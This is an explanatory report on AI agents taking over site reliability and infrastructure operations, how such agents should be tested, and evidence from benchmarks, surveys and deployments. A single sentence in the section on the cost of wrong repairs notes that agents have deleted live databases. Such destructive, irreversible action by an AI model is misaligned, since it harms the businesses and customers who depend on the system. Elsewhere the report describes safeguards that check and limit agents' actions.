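# Whether AI agents will operate software and infrastructure autonomously, and what pre-deployment testing that requires

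## What does it mean to operate software, and what was automated before AI agents?

Operating software means keeping a deployed system running: monitoring it, finding and repairing faults, making changes, providing enough capacity and recovering after failures. Writing the software is a separate job, though the same people often do both. For most of the history of computing, people either operated systems themselves or wrote programs that specified each step in advance. Companies now also give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to observe a system, act on it and read the result. Many people expect agents to take over much of the operator's job. Whether they are right, and what tests an agent should pass first, depends a good deal on what the job consists of and how much of it is already automated.

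At large online services, site reliability engineering (SRE) teams do this job, keeping the services available and fast. Google started the discipline in 2003 by asking software engineers to run its services and write programs to replace the manual work. According to Google's *Introduction* to SRE, engineers should spend at most half their time on operational work and the rest writing software that reduces it. Operators have thus been trying to automate their own work for more than twenty years, since long before AI agents.

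### One incident, handled by a person

An online shop might run on four application servers, which build the pages, and one database, which holds the products and orders. Opening a database connection is slow, so each server keeps a pool of open connections and lends one to each request for the tenth of a second the request needs it. One connection can serve ten requests per second, so with 40 connections on each server the shop can handle 1,600. One night at 01:50, a configuration change cuts the pool to 4 connections per server. An engineer had meant that number for a test copy of the shop and saved it in the wrong file. Capacity falls to 160 requests per second while customers are sending 200, and a queue builds up. The servers cancel any request that has waited five seconds, so once the wait grows that long, about one request in five fails and the others take about five seconds each.

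For the operator, this starts with an alert. Response times have been over their threshold for several minutes, so at 02:00 the monitoring system wakes the engineer on call. Google distinguishes alerts, which need a person immediately, from tickets, which can wait a few days, and logs, which nobody reads until something prompts them to.

The next step is triage, which means judging how bad the problem is and limiting the damage. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises making the system work as well as it can before looking for the root cause. The engineer switches off the product recommendations, which also use the database. Pages load a little faster, but the errors continue.

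Diagnosis is a cycle of guesses and tests. The network between the servers and the database may have failed, or the database may be refusing connections. The engineer logs in to an application server, since a firewall might block her laptop but let the server through, and connects to the database with the shop's own credentials. The connection works at once, which counts against both guesses. The servers' processors are nearly idle, so overload is unlikely. She then looks at the connection pool and finds all four connections busy and about 200 requests waiting on each server. Google recommends asking what changed in the system last, and by its count changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. She checks the change log and finds the edit of 01:50.

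She first repairs one server by setting its pool back to 40. That server recovers while the other three stay slow, which is about as close to proof of the cause as an operator can get on a live system. Then she corrects the file and applies it to every server. Checking the repair takes longer than making it, because she watches until the queues are empty, the errors have stopped and the database is handling the restored number of connections. In the morning she writes a report, which SRE teams call a postmortem, on what happened, why, and what would prevent it. Google's *Eliminating Toil* points out that closing the ticket for an alert does not keep the same fault from coming back. To prevent this one, she might add a rule that rejects any pool smaller than 20 on the live shop.

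### What earlier automation does with the same incident

The oldest form of automation is the runbook, a procedure for a known kind of incident, written as text for a person or a script for a machine. Google found that engineers with a written playbook restore service roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvise. Suppose the shop has a script that responds to a slow-page alert by restarting the application servers, because a restart fixed the last few slowdowns. The servers restart, read the configuration file, open four connections each and are slow again. A well-made script then stops and notifies a person. In a chapter on the history of its own automation, Google describes similar repair scripts, which teams could run every 15 minutes and which stopped and notified a person after several failures.

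A script can also do harm when a situation only looks like the one its author planned for. Google engineers had configured a storage cluster of several petabytes to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, a setup program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and it wiped the whole cluster. The dataset survived only because there were live copies elsewhere.

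Autoscaling adds and removes servers as the load changes. A common rule is:

new number of servers = current number × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up

If the rule measures processor load, it would make the shop's problem worse. The servers are waiting rather than computing, so their load is perhaps 12% against a target of 60%. The formula gives 4 × 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8, or one server after rounding. Only the minimum of four servers set by the engineers stops the autoscaler from removing connections the shop needs. A rule based on response time happens to work better. Each extra server adds four connections, enough for 40 more requests per second, so six servers can keep up with the shop's 200. The alert clears and the engineers sleep, but the fault remains. If daytime traffic is 1,000 requests per second, the shop will need more than 25 servers to do what four did the day before.

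Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers and their settings in text files, which a tool such as Puppet or Chef then applies to the machines. The tool compares the files with the machines' current state and changes the machines to match. In this incident, the tool copied the faulty 4 from the file to the servers, and because the two then matched, it had nothing to correct. If an operator repairs the running servers by hand but forgets to change the file, the next scheduled run will put the 4 back. The practice does provide a history of every change, so an operator can undo the edit by changing one line.

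It also lets a change be applied gradually, which is the one older technique that could have dealt with the whole incident. Google recommends rolling changes out in stages, detecting problems quickly and reversing the change automatically when they appear. Had the shop changed one server first, that server could have handled only 40 of its 50 requests per second. Comparing it with the other servers would have shown the slowdown, and the release program could have restored the old value before anyone woke up, without needing any intelligence. But this works only for changes that pass through the release program. The shop, like many real organisations, releases its code that way but sends its configuration files straight to every server.

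Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014, runs programs on large groups of machines by means of a loop. Engineers declare a desired state, for instance four healthy copies of the shop's application. The loop observes the actual state, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this for as long as the system exists. When a machine dies, Kubernetes starts the missing copy elsewhere. During the shop's incident four copies should be running and four are running, so it does nothing. (If the slow servers also miss their health checks, it restarts them, with the same result as the script.)

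Within their domain, these loops do far better than people. Moving the main copy of Google's advertising database to another machine once took 30 to 90 minutes of manual work. Decider, a program Google completed in 2009, did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, and the team's routine operational work fell by 95%. Under Borg, the in-house predecessor of Kubernetes, thousands of machines broke down, went for repair and returned to service every day without any effort from the engineers. But these loops cannot detect that the desired state itself is wrong, as it was in the shop.

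IBM had announced a much wider version of the idea, called autonomic computing, in 2001. Administrators would state goals, and systems would configure, repair, tune and protect themselves. The name came from the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. An IBM vice president, Irving Wladawsky-Berger, stressed at the time that he did not mean "any far out AI project". In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi date the programme to a speech on 8 March that year, in which IBM's research director, Paul Horn, named complexity as the industry's most important challenge. They also cite data attributing about 40% of outages to operator error, and blame these errors more on the complexity of the systems than on the operators' training.

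The design is still the clearest account of what an automatic operator has to do. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) give each component a manager that runs through four phases (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) using a shared store of knowledge. For the shop, the manager would measure response times, recognise a slowdown, look up the policy for slowdowns and carry it out. Much depends on what the store contains. In the paper's account of self-repair, the system diagnoses a fault from its log files and looks for a known software patch that matches. If it finds none, it alerts a human programmer. The products that followed did less than the paper envisioned. Datamation described IBM policy software that followed rules supplied by a developer, such as when a database should make its backups. Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004) mentions a monitoring product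 that allocated more servers when transactions slowed down. In the shop, that product would have restored the service without fixing the cause, as the autoscaler did.

In 2016 the research firm Gartner defined the term AIOps for tools that apply machine learning to operational data. Such a tool learns from past measurements what is normal, flags departures from it and groups alerts that seem related. In the shop it might combine sixty alerts from checkout, search and login into one incident, flag the waiting time for connections as unusual, and list the 01:50 edit as a likely cause because it came just before the trouble. That is an advance, since nothing else in the shop had pointed to the cause. The tool then passes the incident to a person or starts a script that someone has assigned to this pattern in advance. It also raises false alarms. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report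 in *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google uses AI in its own operations, that anomalies in noisy systems do not always mean harm to users, and that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure.

### What an agent adds, and what it gives up

In all of these systems, someone had decided before the incident what action each situation should trigger. An agent instead chooses each step based on what it has just observed. Given the shop's alert, it might check each page's response time and find that all are slow. It then checks processor load, finds 12%, and rejects overload as the cause. Next it checks what the requests are waiting for, finds the full pool, reads the change log and proposes restoring the old value. If the repair doesn't work, the agent can investigate again. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google's agent for this kind of work, AI Operator,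 waits for a set period after a repair and, if the alert has not cleared, starts a new investigation and forms a new plan.

The agent differs from a script partly in degree. Scripts branch too, and an engineer could write one that checks the size of the pool, as somebody probably will after this incident, but somebody has to think of that check first. The agent can use general knowledge about connection pools from its training to follow a path that nobody at the company foresaw.

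A drawback of AI agents is that the same input can lead to different actions. With identical data, an agent might restore the pool on Monday and restart the database on Tuesday. This happens because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A small difference early on, such as which log the agent opens first, can then lead to a different diagnosis. Small changes in the input, like the order of two log lines, may have the same effect.

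Consistency was much of the reason for automating. Google regards it as in many ways the primary value of automation for known procedures with a clear scope, since no person performs an action the same way hundreds of times. When a script has an error, an engineer can correct the faulty line and the error is gone for good. With an agent, the engineer can reword the instructions, restrict the tools or change the model, but then has to run more trials to find out whether the behaviour has changed and whether anything else has changed with it. Agents are inconsistent, as people on call are, and in this respect they resemble the operator more than the automation that engineers already know how to test.

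### Four degrees of autonomy

How much this inconsistency matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do with its conclusions. Google uses a scale from L0, where people do everything, to L4. Levels L1 to L4 correspond to four degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | The agent's part in the shop's incident | The person's part | Google's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Names the pool setting as the likely cause | Decides on a repair and carries it out | L1 |
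| Propose for approval | Prepares the change from 4 back to 40 and makes it after approval | Reads the plan and approves or refuses it | L2 |
| Act within fixed limits | Restores the old value without asking, because the engineers have allowed it to undo recent configuration changes | Sets the limits, receives a notice, handles every case outside them | L3 |
| Act alone | Chooses and orders its own steps, tries another repair if one fails, and closes the incident | Reads the report afterwards | L4 |

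The idea of such a ladder predates language models. On Ganek and Corbi's 2003 scale, systems at the "predictive" level recommend actions for staff to approve and start, while systems at the "adaptive" level act by themselves. Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over decisions gradually, as the technology improved and they came to trust it more. The hard step is moving from human approval to autonomous action within limits, which removes the last human check before a change is made. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this step critical and say it requires substantially more rigour, in proportion to the risk of unsupervised actions.

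An agent's degree of autonomy depends on the kind of action, and it can change from one minute to the next. The shop might let its agent restart a server without asking but require approval for any action on the database. At Google, a separate program checks each action that an agent requests. If it finds the risk too high at that moment, it lowers the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer. An agent can also act alone and still have limited permissions. At L4, it plans the whole response itself but may have only a short list of tools.

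### Testing the model and testing the agent

To test a model, evaluators give it text, such as the alert and an extract from the logs, and grade its answer. A deployed agent consists of the model, the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and runs its loop), the permissions, and the environment it works in. Testing the agent requires running all of these against a working system and then checking the system's state, because a correct explanation of the fault does little for customers if the connection pool still has four connections.

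Each part can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. Suppose the harness keeps only the last 200 lines of long logs, which cuts out the 01:50 edit, 230 lines from the end. A model that solves the incident as a written problem will now blame the network. AI Operator is designed with this kind of problem in mind. It keeps the text for each step as short as possible, because the model may otherwise lose track or invent things over a long incident.

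An agent's permissions determine how much damage its mistakes can do. An agent that can only read wastes the engineer's time with a wrong diagnosis. One that holds its developer's standing credentials could, in an example from Papapanagiotou and colleagues, bring down a company's serving infrastructure worldwide through a single bad prompt. Google therefore doesn't let the model act on its systems directly. A program checks the agent's requests by making a trial run, confirming that the action concerns an open incident, and looking for other actions already in progress. It applies the same rules to requests from people and agents. Testing the model alone would not show whether these safeguards are in place.

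The environment is the hardest part to reproduce. If a test copy of the shop lacks the scheduled run that applies the configuration files, an agent that sets the pool to 40 on the running servers passes the test. In the live shop, the same repair lasts only until the next run, and then the pages slow down again. In 2003, Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems with the size and complexity of real ones. They suggested that it might be possible to test new components in place, alongside older ones that people already trusted.

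## Why might AI agents take over operation, and what speaks against it?

An agent can act differently on the same data, which makes it harder to test than a script. Many people in the industry still expect agents to do most of the operator's work within a few years. Some cite tasks that agents can do and scripts cannot. Others cite the growing size of the systems, the speed and price of an agent's work, or how quickly models have improved.

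### Faults that nobody foresaw

Live systems keep producing faults that no script's author anticipated. Proponents argue that an agent can reason about these faults as they arise, and so can take over the work that earlier automation left to people. Jim Frey, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, makes this case in TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026). He points out that older AIOps platforms ran on rules that people had to change by hand, whereas an agent can gather data and decide for itself what to do next.

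In *The Bitter Lesson for Software*, the bloggers floatingcomputer and Rowan also compare software to machine learning, where researchers used to build chess heuristics and grammar rules into their programs by hand until general methods with more computing power beat them. They expect agents to displace much hand-written software in the same way. But they expect infrastructure and low-level systems to remain in code, because the work is repetitive and easy to measure. On that view, an agent could still be on call, but it probably wouldn't replace the autoscaler.

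Nobody can write a test for a fault that nobody has thought of. Suppose the shop's engineers try their agent on a hundred past incidents and it repairs 95. That is good evidence that it can handle familiar faults such as full connection pools and dead servers, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a new one, such as the payment provider changing its response format. Yet the shop wanted an agent for that kind of fault. A well-made script would stop and call a person because none of its rules apply, whereas an agent can nearly always find something plausible to try next.

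People also meet new faults without having passed a test on them, so the objection doesn't show that agents will fail, but it does mean that a good record on familiar incidents is not enough. Jonathan Lebert, who leads AIOps work at the consultancy Booz Allen, told TechTarget that companies should let the agent do the reasoning and leave validation and execution to deterministic systems. This limits the damage but also makes the agent less general. An agent that may only choose among twenty approved repairs cannot carry out any other, even when it has correctly worked out that the shop needs it.

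### Systems that people can no longer follow

The argument from scale is that agents will have to operate systems because these are growing faster than people's ability to understand them. AI-written code makes this more pressing because it sends operations teams more defects and vulnerabilities than they can review. Companies are also building data centres that draw gigawatts of power, and Cisco executives expect AI-related network traffic to triple in three years. Another Omdia analyst, Roy Illsley, concludes that companies will eventually want to remove the human from the loop because people are "slowing down everything".

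Zhenfeng Cao states the argument mathematically in a paper summarised by guillermopower in *When the Agent Becomes the Software*. If each of n components may or may not interact with each of the others, the number of possible arrangements grows roughly as 2^(n²). Five components have 20 possible one-way links, which gives 2^20, or about a million, arrangements. Ten components have 90 possible links and about 10^27 arrangements. The human capacity to reason about interactions stays about the same. Dividing a system into modules helps, but in Cao's view it does not change this kind of growth.

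The formula proves less than it seems to, because it counts every system that engineers could have built, while the operator has to understand only the one she runs. In the shop, she followed a single chain from the slow page to the server, the connection pool and the configuration file. If 2^(n²) is too much for a person, it is also too much for an agent, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent may well follow longer chains than a person can, but showing that requires evidence about agents.

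The larger weakness is that the need for autonomous operation does not show that anyone can supply it. The need has existed at least since IBM announced autonomic computing 25 years ago, and the products that followed did not meet it. The pressure of scale does make it likely that companies will deploy agents before anyone has shown that the agents are reliable.

### Minutes instead of hours

An outage costs a company money for as long as it lasts. An agent starts work at once, at any hour, and works faster than a person, so waiting for an engineer to wake up costs the company more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

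Vendors make stronger claims. A post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) claims that autonomous incident response cuts the time to resolve an incident from hours to minutes. The post gives no data and refers readers to StackGen, a company that builds such agents. Microsoft describes agents that start work when a ticket arrives or data changes, and it calls agents the emerging "primary operators of enterprise software". Microsoft means that agents use the software, for example to build a spreadsheet, and its example is a finance manager with an untidy dataset. That example doesn't show whether an agent can repair the service the spreadsheet runs on.

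The price of the models is a weak objection to using agents, and it is getting weaker. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These are heavy users, and an agent that works only during incidents would cost far less. It would cost more if it also watched the system continuously, or if a second model checked each of its actions. Atindriyo Sanyal of Galileo, which sells a cheaper alternative, told a Cisco audience that checking with a second model does not scale to millions of transactions. Prices are also falling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

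The price of a wrong repair matters more. Suppose an outage costs the shop $100 a minute and the agent ends it 40 minutes sooner than an engineer would, which saves $4,000. If p is the chance that the agent makes a harmful repair instead, and L is the cost of that harm, the agent is worth using when

(1 − p) × 4,000 > p × L

If a wrong repair means another hour of downtime, L is $6,000, and the agent pays for itself as long as it is wrong less than 40% of the time. If a wrong repair deletes the order database and costs $400,000, the agent pays for itself only if it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Agents have deleted live databases. The argument from speed is therefore strong for repairs that an engineer can undo, such as restarting a server, and weak for the others. The argument also depends on p, which a company can learn only by testing.

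### How fast the models improve

The argument with the most data behind it is that the length of software task a model can complete has grown exponentially for years, and nobody has identified a limit close by. Most incidents take a person minutes or hours, which is already shorter than the tasks the newest models can complete in tests. If the trend continues and also holds for operations, agents will soon be able to handle most incidents.

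Nearly all the data come from METR. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

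P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the figures. Those two values put b at about 0.8. The curve then gives a success rate of about 73% for a fault that takes a person 40 minutes, and reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. METR reports no 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones. The half-minute figure is therefore only a rough illustration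 of how much shorter the horizon becomes when the work demands high reliability.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It made this estimate in January, before a correction to its method in March. The horizon grows roughly threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

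The newest values are also the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, puts the horizon of Mythos Preview at about 4 hours for 80% success.

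The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

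In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models' judgment lagged behind, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

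Progress may even be accelerating. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

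### Whether coding tasks predict operations

There is some reason to expect AI agents to improve at operations as well as at software development. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, which is close to what an operator does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software, for instance at self-driving and at agents that use a computer's screen, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely. This evidence doesn't show how good agents are at operations now.

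However, METR's tasks are much tidier than an incident. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear, a program can score the result, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. In the shop, customers keep arriving while the agent works, a colleague may be changing the same servers, and a repair that looks fine at 02:30 may fail under the morning's traffic. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

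Reliability is a bigger obstacle than task length. The pool incident would take an engineer perhaps 40 minutes, well within a 12-hour horizon, but a horizon only reflects average success over tasks of a certain length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. An operator would need to know which of these groups an incident belongs to before giving it to the agent.

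OpenAI's data from its own research work bear more directly on the question because they come from tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents did best at monitoring training runs, the part of an operator's job that only requires watching, where they succeeded 79% of the time. They succeeded 35% of the time at launching training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

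From these data and similar figures from Google, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The comparison is still problematic because employees may give agents harder work as the models improve, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the models' ability. OpenAI itself warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

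A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. The trend is good evidence that agents will improve at operations, but weak evidence of when they will be reliable enough to work without approval.

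### Errors that accumulate

A time horizon also concerns one task at a time, whereas an operator keeps changing the same system for years. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research, tested what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields of work, including the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original. The researchers chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the result with the original.

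Each field had its own comparison program, so that trivial changes would not count as errors. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. Across all 19 models, the average was 50%.

In the main experiment by Laban and colleagues, models corrupted 25% of the documents' content. TechTarget misreported this as agents corrupting the documents 25% of the time, but the models had no tools and so were not agents. When the researchers repeated the test with tools for four OpenAI models, scores fell by an average of 6 percentage points, though GPT-5.4 lost only 3. Corey Quinn, a cloud economist quoted in the TechTarget article, took the drop as proof that tools make models worse on the benchmark.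 Laban and colleagues are more cautious because they used a basic harness and deliberately left out tasks that a short program could solve.

For operations, the pattern of errors matters more than the average. Models made many nearly perfect round trips and then lost 10 points or more in a single one, and these rare failures caused about 80% of the total damage. With GPT-5.4, 14% of runs contained such a failure after two edits and 55% after twenty. A short trial would miss most of these failures. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after twenty GPT-5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

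The 25% figure probably does not apply to operations. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models had practically no loss, and the files that describe servers look more like code than like recipes. The shop also keeps every version of its configuration, so a program could reject an edit that changes lines it should not touch, whereas the models in the test had no original to compare with. Models are also improving quickly. Between two versions 16 months apart, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5%. An operator should still be concerned that a long series of good changes is weak evidence that the next one will be good.

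Agents' performance drops similarly in software development. On EvoClaw, a benchmark that Cao's paper cites, agents solved over 80% of isolated programming tasks but at most 38% when each task built on the results of earlier ones, according to guillermopower.

### What remains for people

If agents become good enough to handle most incidents, they will create a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the hard cases, which need the most skill. But people keep a skill only by using it, and automation removes the routine work on which operators used to practise. When the automatic system fails, the person who takes over is less skilled than her predecessors were and faces a harder problem.

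Having a person watch the automation does not solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more data, the person cannot check them as they are made and can only judge whether the results look reasonable. Illsley describes the same situation from the company's side when he complains that people slow everything down. He wants to remove the person, but if the company still calls her in when the automation fails, Bainbridge's problem gets worse.

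If the shop has 100 incidents a year and the agent resolves 95, the engineer sees only the five it could not. She may get the call at 02:40, after the agent has restarted two servers and changed the pool on a third. She has to work out both what was wrong originally and what the agent has done to the system since. The agent can give her a summary, which the automation of 1983 could not, but the summary rests on the same diagnosis that has just failed.

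Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. The shop could let its engineers handle every tenth incident themselves, though it would lose some of the time the agent saves. Her argument implies that engineers will get slower at hard incidents after agents take over the routine ones, not that agents cannot do the work. A company could check this in its own records. If its engineers resolved hard incidents as quickly as before for several years without extra training, that would be evidence against her.

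### Forecasts with dates

Most forecasts of autonomous operation come from people who sell the means to achieve it. *Assistant, collaborator, fully autonomous*, by Dutta and Stryker at IBM, predicts three eras of business software: assistance until 2026, collaboration in 2027 and 2028, and full autonomy from 2029. The post CNCF published puts autonomy a year earlier. Cotra's forecast concerns only METR's benchmark, but it is the easiest to check.

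| Forecast | Author's interest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026: a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Works at METR, which produces the measure | A horizon far outside 15 to 40 hours, her range from the 20th to the 80th percentile |
| Illsley in TechTarget, June 2026: the use of agents to run infrastructure will accelerate within 12 to 18 months | Omdia, his employer, belongs to TechTarget's parent company | By the end of 2027, no more teams let agents act without approval than in mid-2026 |
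| CNCF: fully autonomous infrastructure will be the standard for large companies in 2028 | The post promotes StackGen's agents | At the end of 2028, most large companies still require approval for routine infrastructure changes |
| Dutta and Stryker: almost entirely autonomous business software from 2029 | IBM sells watsonx Orchestrate, a product for building agents | At the end of 2028, companies still connect their programs by hand; after 2029, employees still carry out most steps themselves |

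By March, Cotra considered her predictions for software engineering much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her underestimate deserves serious consideration from people who doubt forecasts of rapid progress.

The two vendor forecasts are hard to refute because "autonomous" is such a broad term. In IBM's third era, people still set the goals and limits, and an administrator might send every invoice over $10,000 to the finance department for approval. People also define the objectives at the level the CNCF post predicts companies will reach next. Both forecasts could come true even if agents only act within fixed limits, and neither specifies a maximum error rate for its autonomous systems.

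The CNCF post predicted that autonomous infrastructure would be standard at leading technology companies in 2026. TechTarget reports that in a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals, 28.5% said they used AI for autonomous actions on their networks, but the survey was not limited to leading companies.

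## Where do AI agents operate real systems today?

Companies already use AI agents on live software, mostly to investigate incidents and suggest repairs. A few say their agents also change live systems without asking first, usually in minor or routine incidents. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell agents, language models or cloud services, and hardly any give error rates.

### What the surveys count

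In May 2026, Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research surveyed 330 IT professionals about their use of AI in networking decisions only, and 28.5% reported autonomous actions. According to TechTarget, another 60% used AI recommendations together with automation that a person starts, 10% used recommendations alone and 1.2% used only alerts. His earlier surveys had usually found about 20% using alerts, 60% recommendations and 20% autonomous actions. If the samples are comparable, autonomous actions rose by about 8 points and recommendations, with or without automation, by about 10, while the use of alerts alone fell from about 20% to 1.2%.

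The 60% correspond roughly to agents that propose a change for approval. The 28.5% combine agents that act within fixed limits with agents that act alone, and may include programs that aren't agents, such as one that moves traffic off a busy link by a fixed rule. A company that lets AI pick the office Wi-Fi channel also counts the same as one that lets it reconfigure the main routers.

Omdia's survey, from the same month, produced a much higher number. Of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America, 81% named IT operations as an area where they were using, piloting or planning to use AI agents. The figure counts a company whose agent restarts servers every night the same as one that has only budgeted for an agent next year. It also doesn't show what agents are allowed to do at the companies that already use them. To measure that, researchers would have to ask which changes an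 agent can make without approval and how many it made last month.

Laliberte asked what holds companies back from autonomous actions. The most common answer, given by 59.7%, was trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it.

### Agents that investigate and advise

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, gave the first investigation of its alarms to an agent. The team runs the service that passes users' requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. An alarm there can result from a lack of capacity, a fraud attack, a faulty release or a badly chosen threshold, and the evidence for each is in a different log or account.

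A program monitors the ticket queue and starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The agent is given an index of 107 playbooks and opens the one that fits the alarm, because putting all the instructions in the prompt stops working at about ten playbooks. When the evidence is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stopping midway. An AI agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query that supported it. The engineer on call read it and replied with one sentence. The agent had ruled out several explanations but left two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity, which need different repairs.

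A week earlier, the agent had gone further when another new model seemed to be short of capacity everywhere. It matched each error to the part of the service that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated units. This led to the discovery of uneven quotas and a hidden bug in another team's software. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident.

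Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. The team gives the agent read-only access to its AWS accounts, and an engineer decides what to do about the diagnosis. The percentage alone is weak evidence of how much authority the agent has or how much risk it poses. If the engineer at the online shop had made 31 checks before changing the connection pool, 96.9% of her steps would also have been reads.

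Somarouthu doesn't report what share of the diagnoses were correct. Engineers have made hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, but these figures don't give an error rate because one bad run may need several corrections and unnoticed mistakes go uncorrected. The system adds each correction to every later session, so bad corrections spread along with good ones. Somarouthu admits that the program collecting these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

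Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's model Claude available, says Claude can't really fix the company's incidents. "It's a no," he says in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon conference in London, adding that if it could, his team might not need to hire so many people. He gives this assessment even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting Claude as a good operator.

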